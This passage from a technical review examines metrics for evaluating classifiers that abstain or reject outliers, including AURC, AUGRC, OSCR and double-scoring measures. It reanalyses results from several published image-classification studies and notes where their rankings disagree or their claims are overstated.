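Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a plausible distribution of costs and averaging the losses over it. They tested this on data from a wind farm that has to decide whether to sell electricity a day ahead. They compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by profit, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The median was 0.16 for both of their metrics and −0.07 for the area under the retention curve. Their result was the best in the test,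 but it is still weak agreement. Across repeated samples, the middle 90% of values ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one metric and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. Their approach also needs predicted probabilities, so it cannot directly evaluate a score such as the distance from the training data.

### Estimating an area from a test set

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that for an unlimited population, AURC equals the average loss with each input weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with the same or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 at the median of confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. The sum 1/i + … + 1/n derived above is the finite-sample version of this weight. For the most confident input, it is 2.9 in a test set of ten and 9.8 in a test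 set of 10,000.

They also consider a second version, ln((n + 1)/i), which is always slightly smaller. With ten inputs, an error at the top adds 0.240 under this version instead of 0.293. Both versions are biased in small samples, but their error shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n) or faster. In tests on random batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs, both approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. SELE, an approximation that Franc, Prusa and Voracek had proposed as a training objective, did not do so reliably. It was usually too low, and doubling it usually made it too high.

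*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) computes AUGRC by joining the points with straight lines and warns that using a plain sum instead can change a comparison. For example, one classifier might make a single error on ten inputs, at rank 2, while another makes four, at ranks 7 to 10. Straight lines give AUGRC values of 0.085 and 0.080, which favours the second classifier, but the plain sum gives 0.09 and 0.10, which favours the first. The plain sum exceeds the straight-line value by 1/(2n²) for every error, so it penalises the less accurate classifier more. The difference becomes negligible on large test sets.

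Tied scores also need a rule, because otherwise the area can depend on how the file is sorted. *ShiftGuard* and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* both average over all possible orders within a tied group.

Papers should also state the range of coverage over which they compute AURC. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) attempted to reproduce a study that reported an AURC of 0.311 for two different scores. The two scores rank the same 73.7% of answers first, which would explain the identical areas if the original study computed them only up to that coverage. But the study also reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking, which would have scored about 0.01 over that range. Because the original range was unclear, the reproduction computed AURC over both the shorter range and full coverage. The methods ranked in the same order both times, with smaller differences over the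 shorter range.

Cross-validation, in which a tester trains several models on different parts of the data, raises a similar problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes one area for each of five models and one for their pooled predictions. The pooled area can differ considerably from the separate areas because each model has its own confidence scale, and pooling ranks all the predictions together. The paper bases its conclusions on the separate areas, which is the better choice if a clinic would use only one model.

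### Setting limits instead of averaging

A user who knows what the system must achieve can state those requirements as limits. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc and colleagues look for the setting with the lowest selective risk that accepts at least a given share of inliers and at most a given share of outliers. The user then doesn't have to decide how many misclassified inliers are as bad as one accepted outlier.

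| Abstention rate | Share of inliers accepted | Share of outliers accepted | Share of accepted inputs that are inliers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.083 |
| 20% | 0.925 | 0.300 | 0.925 | 0.061 |
| 40% | 0.731 | 0.075 | 0.975 | 0.034 |

Suppose the system must accept at least 90% of inliers and at most 35% of outliers. The 0% and 10% rows accept too many outliers and the 40% row accepts too few inliers, so only the 20% row qualifies, with a selective risk of 0.061. A user who knows the outlier share can replace the limit on outliers with a minimum share of inliers among accepted inputs. If that minimum is 0.90, again only the 20% row qualifies. If half of the inputs were outliers, however, the row's inlier share would drop to 0.755 and it would fail.

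With a threshold between those in the rows, the system could reject slightly more inputs and still accept 90% of inliers, giving a selective risk of about 0.058. As long as rejecting more inputs lowers the selective risk, the best setting for a single score is the one that accepts the fewest inliers allowed. The limit on outliers then only determines whether the system passes. The limit matters more for a system that combines two scores, because the developer can shift weight towards the outlier score until the system meets it.

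Some limits can't be met at any threshold. The invented system, for example, can't accept 95% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers, because it accepts only about 84% of inliers when it accepts 20% of outliers. Franc and colleagues mark such a system as "unable" instead of giving it a number, as they did for one detector in their synthetic test. The mark is accurate but harsh, because a system that accepts 20.1% of outliers gets the same mark as one that accepts 90%. Franc and colleagues recommend first plotting the share of inliers accepted against the share of outliers accepted, to see which limits are feasible.

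In their image tests, they required every method to accept 80% of inliers and set the limit on accepted outliers at the highest share that any method accepted, so every method passed. That limit, which ranged from 8% to 29% across the six pairs of datasets, reflects the weakest method in each test rather than any user's needs. Someone comparing products should set the limits based on the application and accept that some products may fail.

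A user can also fix the error rate and look for the highest coverage. Among the four rows in the example, the 20% row has the highest coverage with at most 15% wrong answers, and the 40% row has the highest with at most 10%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that, without outliers, the best strategy has the same form whichever quantity the user fixes. It accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold and, if necessary, decides at random on those exactly at the threshold.

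The developer should choose the threshold on validation data and then check the limits on separate test data, because a threshold that just meets a limit on the validation set will often fail to meet it on new inputs. With 200 outliers, a measured share of 0.30 has a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.36, so the margin in the 20% row is slightly too small for a limit of 0.35. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of systems that identify molecules from mass spectra, builds in a safety margin by using an algorithm to pick a threshold that should keep the error rate below a target with a chosen level of confidence. It then checks the error rate on held-out data.

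A limit on outliers, unlike one on inliers, also requires a sample of outliers similar to those in deployment. Franc and colleagues need no such limit in their 2024 paper because the combined error already counts accepted outliers. However, testers still need outliers to measure that error.

### The best attainable curve

Accuracy after abstention depends on both the classifier and the rejector, so it helps to compare the system with one that pairs the same classifier with a perfect rejector, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this as its reference. If A is the accuracy at full coverage, the best possible accuracy is 1 when coverage is at most A, and A divided by coverage when coverage is higher.

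In the invented example, the classifier can answer 720 of the 1,000 inputs correctly. At 80% coverage, it gives 800 answers. At most 720 of them can be right, so answered accuracy cannot exceed 0.90.

| Coverage | Best possible answered accuracy | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.031 |
| 60% | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.058 |

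At 80% coverage, a better rejector could add at most 3 percentage points to accuracy. Reaching an accuracy of 0.95 at that coverage requires improving the classifier. The area between the two curves, known as excess AURC, is about 0.053 here.

The gap is useful for diagnosis but not for choosing a system. In the earlier example, one classifier made one error in ten answers, at rank 2, and the other made four, at ranks 7 to 10. At 80% coverage, the first gets 7 of 8 answers right and has a gap of 0.125, because a perfect rejector would have removed its only error. The second gets 6 of 8 right and has no gap, but a user would still be better off with the first.

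Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes:

- Some labels are unpredictable from the input, so no rejector could know which answers are right.
- The model may be too simple to represent the best classification rule.
- The confidence score may put wrong answers ahead of right ones.
- A finite test set makes both the threshold and the accuracy uncertain.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the test data may differ from the training data.

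They also give a formula meant to bound the gap by the sum of these terms, but it can fail as printed. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and every input has a 20% chance of being a 1. A classifier that always answers 1 has an accuracy of 0.2 at any coverage. At 20% coverage the best possible accuracy is 1, so the gap is 0.8. The term for unpredictable labels is 0.2, and the printed term for a model that is too simple is 0, because it compares the wrong probabilities. Measuring the second term as the accuracy lost relative to the best rule, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, fixes the bound in this case. Their experiments measure the gap directly, so the error in the formula does not affect them.

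In those experiments, larger networks came closer to the best attainable curve on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The curves were lower for images whose labels human annotators disagreed on. Changing the confidence score helped only if it changed the ranking of the inputs. Temperature scaling brought the networks' probabilities closer to their actual accuracy but hardly changed the gap between their curves and the best attainable one. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that gap the most.

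The gap also grew when the test images differed more from the training images, both with artificial corruptions and with tissue images from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot leave the rejection of outliers to future work, but the best attainable curve still applies when a test includes outliers, as in the table above, because computing it requires only the number of inputs that the classifier can answer correctly.

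## Experiments in which the metrics rank methods differently

The invented test set shows that the metrics can disagree, but not how often this happens in real comparisons. Two research groups documented such disagreements in 2023, one using synthetic data and small images, the other using larger image collections. A 2026 study examined the problem again with newer methods and a separate threshold for each kind of failure.

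### A synthetic test with known distributions

Franc and colleagues drew inliers from three overlapping classes on a line, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and made a quarter of all inputs outliers. Because they knew the distributions, they could calculate the best possible classifier, its true chance of error at each point and the true outlier-to-inlier density ratio. They paired this classifier with each of four rejectors. One ranked inputs by the density ratio alone and another by the chance of error alone. A fixed mix added 0.2 times the density ratio to the chance of error, and in a free mix the tester chose the weight. Each rejector had to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers.

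| Rejector | AUROC | Selective risk within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only (best outlier detector) | 0.88 | 0.157 |
| Fixed mix | 0.86 | 0.143 |
| Chance of error only (best error detector) | 0.76 | cannot meet the limits |
| Free mix | 0.88 | 0.133 |

The results depend on where the outliers lie. The paper gives their centre as 3, but this must be a misprint, because the error detector would then have an AUROC of about 0.36. A centre of 2 reproduces the published 0.76. The outliers therefore lie between the second and third classes, close to the point where the classifier switches from one label to the other (about 1.86).

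With the centre at 2 and 70% of inliers accepted, the outlier detector rejects everything between about 1.1 and 2.9. This removes many mistakes between the second and third classes, but none of those around 0, where the first and second classes overlap. It also accepts only about 5% of outliers when the limit allows 20%, so it rejects inliers to exclude outliers that it could have accepted.

The error detector rejects inputs around both 0 and 2. Almost no outliers lie near 0, so it still accepts about a third of the outliers. Its selective risk would be about 0.12, the lowest of the four, but it accepts more outliers than the limit allows. The free mix accepts outliers up to the limit and uses the rejections this frees up for misclassified inputs around 0.

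The two figures for the free mix come from different weights. Franc and colleagues choose the best weight separately for each point on the ROC curve, and the best weight for detecting outliers does not give the selective risk of 0.133. That risk requires a smaller weight on the density ratio than the fixed mix has, so the rejector that achieves it probably has an AUROC below 0.86. Of the rejectors that meet the limits, a tester who chose by AUROC would pick the one with the highest selective risk.

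### AUROC and OSCR on images

Franc and colleagues then compared six published scores on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, testing each classifier with three sets of outliers. In all six tests, the score with the best AUROC differed from the one with the best open-set classification rate (OSCR).

OSCR is the area under a curve that plots a rate of correct answers against the share of outliers accepted. Definitions differ over the denominator of that rate. Franc and colleagues divide by the number of accepted inliers, so the curve's height is conditional accuracy. The alternative is to divide by the number of all inliers, so that rejecting an inlier that the classifier would have labelled correctly lowers the curve. On the invented test set, OSCR is about 0.93 with the first denominator and 0.83 with the second.

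The choice matters because the version with accepted inliers can improve when outlier detection gets worse. One can compute this version by setting the threshold at each outlier's score in turn and averaging the resulting conditional accuracies. If the rejector scores the outliers as very familiar, these thresholds are strict, so only the easiest inliers are accepted and conditional accuracy is high. The results for the digit classifier follow this pattern. The table compares the maximum softmax probability with ViM, a score that also uses the part of an image's features that varies little across the training images.

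| Outliers | ViM, AUROC | ViM, OSCR | Softmax, AUROC | Softmax, OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.936 | 0.996 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.926 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.860 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

The classifier and the inliers are the same in every row, so only the outliers can change OSCR. For both scores, OSCR rises as AUROC falls. Franc and colleagues argue that the two metrics can disagree because each evaluates only one aspect of a system. But some of the disagreement comes from their version of OSCR. If the denominator included all inliers, OSCR could never exceed AUROC, because the classifier can't correctly answer more inliers than the rejector accepts.

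Selective risk at a fixed share of accepted inliers avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, with 80% of inliers accepted, the risk was 0.00676 for the softmax score, 0.00665 for a nearest-neighbour distance and 0.00652 for the two combined. With roughly 8,000 accepted images, these differences are only one or two mistakes, too few to establish a ranking.

Franc and colleagues also report that combining two scores beat the other approaches on every metric. This is slightly overstated, since a single score had a higher AUROC than either combination in two of the six tests. The result is also less impressive than it sounds, because a combination includes each of its component scores as a special case. When the tester can choose the weight separately at each point of the ROC curve, the combination's AUROC cannot be lower than either component's on the same data.

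### Combined error on larger image collections

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* compares methods by AUC-RC, the area under the curve of combined error against abstention rate. The main tests use c = 0.75 and mix CIFAR-100 inliers with an equal number of outliers from one other dataset. The results are averages over five training runs. Some methods also train on an unlabelled mixture of 10% inliers and 90% miscellaneous images from the internet.

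The table shows some of the published results, where lower is better. MaxLogit uses the network's largest raw output instead of its top probability. DCE, like CCE, adds a "reject" output to the network, but trains it separately from the class labels. The last three rows show the paper's own methods, which add an estimate of the density ratio to the softmax score. Two of them estimate the ratio from the network's internal features, and the third estimates it from the unlabelled mixture.

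| Method | House numbers | Textures | Scenes (LSUN) | Resized LSUN | Scenes (Places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.307 | 0.344 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.338 |
| MaxLogit | 0.281 | 0.332 | 0.302 | 0.368 | 0.327 |
| SIRC, residual score | 0.258 | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| DCE | 0.294 | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.211 | 0.325 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.312 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.305 |
| Plug-in, L1 score | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.318 |
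| Plug-in, residual score | 0.205 | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| Plug-in, learned from the mixture | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.305 |

In each column, at least one plug-in method has the lowest error or ties for it, but none of the three is best on every collection. A developer who did not know which outliers to expect would therefore have to choose among the three without knowing which would do best. The paper describes its best method's advantage as statistically significant in every case. This can't be right for Places, where its table of 95% intervals gives 0.306 ± 0.016 for the best plug-in method and 0.304 ± 0.006 for outlier exposure.

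With ImageNet photographs as inliers, other methods beat both plug-in methods on three of the eight outlier collections. On textures, for example, the better plug-in method had an error of 0.252, compared with 0.219 for SIRC and 0.220 for the softmax score. In another test with 200 ImageNet classes, a nearest-neighbour score did much better than either plug-in method on textures (0.143 against 0.194) but much worse on pictures of food.

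Only the July 2023 version of *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* reports AUROC. Its results show that a better outlier detector can have a higher combined error. On house numbers, DCE had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit (0.770 against 0.682) but also a higher combined error (0.294 against 0.284), though the difference in error is well within the published intervals. The reversal is clearer on textures, where DCE had a slightly higher AUROC than the L1 plug-in method (0.888 against 0.876) but a combined error of 0.258 against 0.241, and the intervals do not overlap. The published version gives errors of 0.258 and 0.245, which keeps the same order.

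Another weakness of these comparisons is that the two figures for DCE may come from different networks. According to its caption, the AUROC table comes from training on a mixture with 50% outliers instead of 90%.

Most of these doubts do not apply to the resized LSUN images. CCE, DCE, outlier exposure and the plug-in method trained on the mixture all detected them almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.995 and 0.998, but their combined errors ranged from 0.187 to 0.212. Since none of the four accepted many outliers once it had rejected half of the images, most of the difference must come from mistakes on inliers, which AUROC does not count.

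### Rankings that depend on the outlier cost

The order of two methods can also change with c. The next table gives the published AUC-RC for house numbers at three outlier costs.

| Method | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.9 | Inlier part | Outlier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.256 | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| MaxLogit | 0.253 | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| CCE | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
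| DCE | 0.303 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last two columns don't appear in the paper but follow from its figures. None of these four rejectors changes its order of rejection when c changes, so

AUC-RC = (1 − c) × inlier part + c × outlier part

The inlier part is the area for misclassified inliers alone, and the outlier part is the area for accepted outliers alone. Two values of c are enough to solve for both parts, and the third is a check. For the softmax score, the formula predicts 0.306 at c = 0.75, and the published value is 0.307.

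CCE accepts fewer outliers than the softmax score but makes about twice as many mistakes on inliers. The two methods tie at c = 0.67, where an accepted outlier counts as much as two misclassified inliers. The softmax score is better below that value and CCE above it. The July 2023 version has slightly different figures for the softmax score (0.261 at c = 0.5 and 0.350 at c = 0.9) but shows the same reversal. The ranking also reverses on three of the other four outlier collections, but on resized LSUN, CCE is better at both ends of the range.

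DCE and MaxLogit have the same combined error at about c = 0.82. At c = 0.75, DCE has the higher AUROC but also the higher combined error. At c = 0.9, it has the higher AUROC and the lower combined error. A reader therefore needs to know how bad it is to accept an outlier before concluding that the method with the higher AUROC is the wrong choice.

The residual plug-in method had the lowest error on house numbers at all three values of c (0.232, 0.205 and 0.187), partly because its rejection rule adapts to c. Under the formula, a higher c brings the problem closer to pure outlier detection. One sentence in the published appendix states the reverse, but the next sentence is consistent with the formula.

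### Separate thresholds for errors and outliers

Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score is unlikely to detect both kinds of failure well, so their system sets separate thresholds on an outlier score and a confidence score. They evaluate the system in two ways.

The first measure, DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring), is the harmonic mean of answered accuracy and the share of all inliers that the system answers correctly. This equals

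F1 = 2 × correct answers / (accepted inputs + inliers)

DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds reaches. The invented system has only one threshold, but its F1 shows how the measure works.

| Abstention rate | Answered accuracy | Share of inliers answered correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.720 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.894 | 0.841 |
| 20% | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
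| 40% | 0.942 | 0.706 | 0.807 |

F1 doesn't require choosing an outlier cost, but maximizing it implies a tolerance for mistakes. The formula implies that rejecting one more input raises F1 only if the classifier's chance of answering it correctly is below half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.67, typical of the CIFAR-100 results below, a classifier at its best setting answers any input that it has more than about a one-in-three chance of getting right. Li and colleagues introduce their work with the example of fire detection, where few users would want a system that answers when it is probably wrong.

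The second measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of inlier coverage and averages these rates over all levels. Accepted outliers count as errors.

Li and colleagues tested both measures on CIFAR-100 with near outliers (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which also show everyday objects) and far outliers (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). The table gives the average error rate, where lower is better, for each score alone and paired with softmax confidence. The Gram score checks whether correlations among the network's features resemble those in the training data.

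| Score | Near, alone | Near, paired | Far, alone | Far, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Gram | 0.536 | 0.201 | 0.549 | 0.313 |
| ViM | 0.271 | 0.198 | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| SIRC (entropy and L1 score) | 0.198 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| Plug-in, residual score | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

On far outliers, Gram was the worst score in the study when used alone and the best when paired with softmax. A likely reason is that Gram orders inliers badly but catches outliers that softmax misses, and in a pair it is needed only to catch those outliers. The result did not hold on ImageNet, where pairing Gram with softmax lowered the error on far outliers only from 0.098 to 0.097.

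A second score helped much less with near outliers than with far ones. The best pairing cut the average error by 3% for near outliers and 15% for far ones on CIFAR-100, and by 6% and 21% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, DS-F1 rose by at most 0.3 points for near outliers and 2.1 for far ones. The error rates themselves are not comparable between near and far outliers, because they depend on how many outliers each test contains. This is probably why CIFAR-100 has a higher error on far outliers, although they are easier to recognise.

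The plug-in rule did little better than softmax in this test, whereas in the paper that introduced it, it reduced the error on house numbers by a third. The two studies used different networks, outliers and weightings of mistakes. With the L1 score, the plug-in rule's results here were almost identical to those of softmax, which suggests that the outlier term hardly affected the order of rejection.

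The best pair of thresholds can't do worse than either score alone on the same test data, because lowering one threshold until every input passes leaves only the other score in use. Li and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds on one set of outliers (CIFAR-10) and tested them on another (handwritten digits), using softmax and ReAct, an outlier score computed after capping unusually large activations in the network.

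| System | F1 with thresholds from validation data | Best possible F1 on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair kept its lead, but it lost 5.9 points when the thresholds were chosen on different outliers, more than the 1.1 points it had gained over ReAct alone. DS-F1 and DS-AURC both use the best thresholds for the test data, so they don't measure this loss.

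A weighted sum also combines two accurate scores better than two separate thresholds do. In the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, which uses such a sum, high confidence can offset a somewhat high density ratio. With the weights from the earlier example, the system should reject an input if 0.3 × (1 − confidence) + 0.6 × density ratio exceeds 0.1.

| Confidence | Density ratio | Sum | Best decision |
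|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.075 | Accept |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.087 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.120 | Reject |

A system with separate thresholds must allow density ratios up to 0.12 and confidences down to 0.75 to accept the first two inputs, so it has to accept the third as well. Separate thresholds may still work well when the scores are rough, since they don't require the two scores to share a scale.

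### Training methods and the two double-scoring measures

Li and colleagues also compared ways of training the network. Their recipe, SURE+, combines blended and distorted training images with an optimiser that favours stable solutions and an average of the network's weights taken during training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax alone, it lowered the average error from 0.202 to 0.173 for near outliers and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far ones. For near outliers, better training therefore reduced the average error several times as much as the best second score did.

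Higher accuracy did not always mean lower error. RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images alongside the originals, had an accuracy of 79.4%. With softmax alone, its average error was lower than that of standard training on near outliers (0.184) but higher on far outliers (0.399).

DS-F1 and DS-AURC also sometimes rank methods differently, as AURC and AUGRC did in the tests by Traub and colleagues. For far outliers on CIFAR-100, SURE+ had its highest DS-F1 with Gram (64.8, against 64.5 with nearest neighbours) but its lowest DS-AURC with nearest neighbours (0.253, against 0.263 with Gram). For near outliers on ImageNet, SURE+ with ReAct had the highest DS-F1 of any combination (78.0), but PixMix, a different training method, had the lowest DS-AURC when paired with the Mahalanobis distance (0.140, against 0.145 for SURE+ with ReAct).

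### Limits of the benchmarks

None of the three studies takes its outlier share from a real application. The share is a quarter in the synthetic test and one half in the main tests of the plug-in methods, and in the other tests it simply follows from the sizes of the collections. A reader can't easily reweight the results to a realistic share, because the published areas combine many thresholds.

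The number of outlier collections is also small. On ImageNet, the residual plug-in method had the lowest error on five of eight. If two methods were equally likely to win on each collection, one chosen in advance would have a 36% chance of winning on at least five of the eight. The collections are not a random sample of what a deployed system will encounter, and several resemble each other, such as the two sets of scenes.

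Apart from the synthetic test, all the data are images, and most outliers come from a different dataset. The results may not hold for a malware classifier given malware from a new hacking group, or for a language model given a question with no correct answer. Li and colleagues also tuned each detector's settings on a validation set that included outliers, choosing those with the highest AUROC. A developer without outliers to tune on could not do this, and one who had them might get a different ranking by tuning for the combined error instead.
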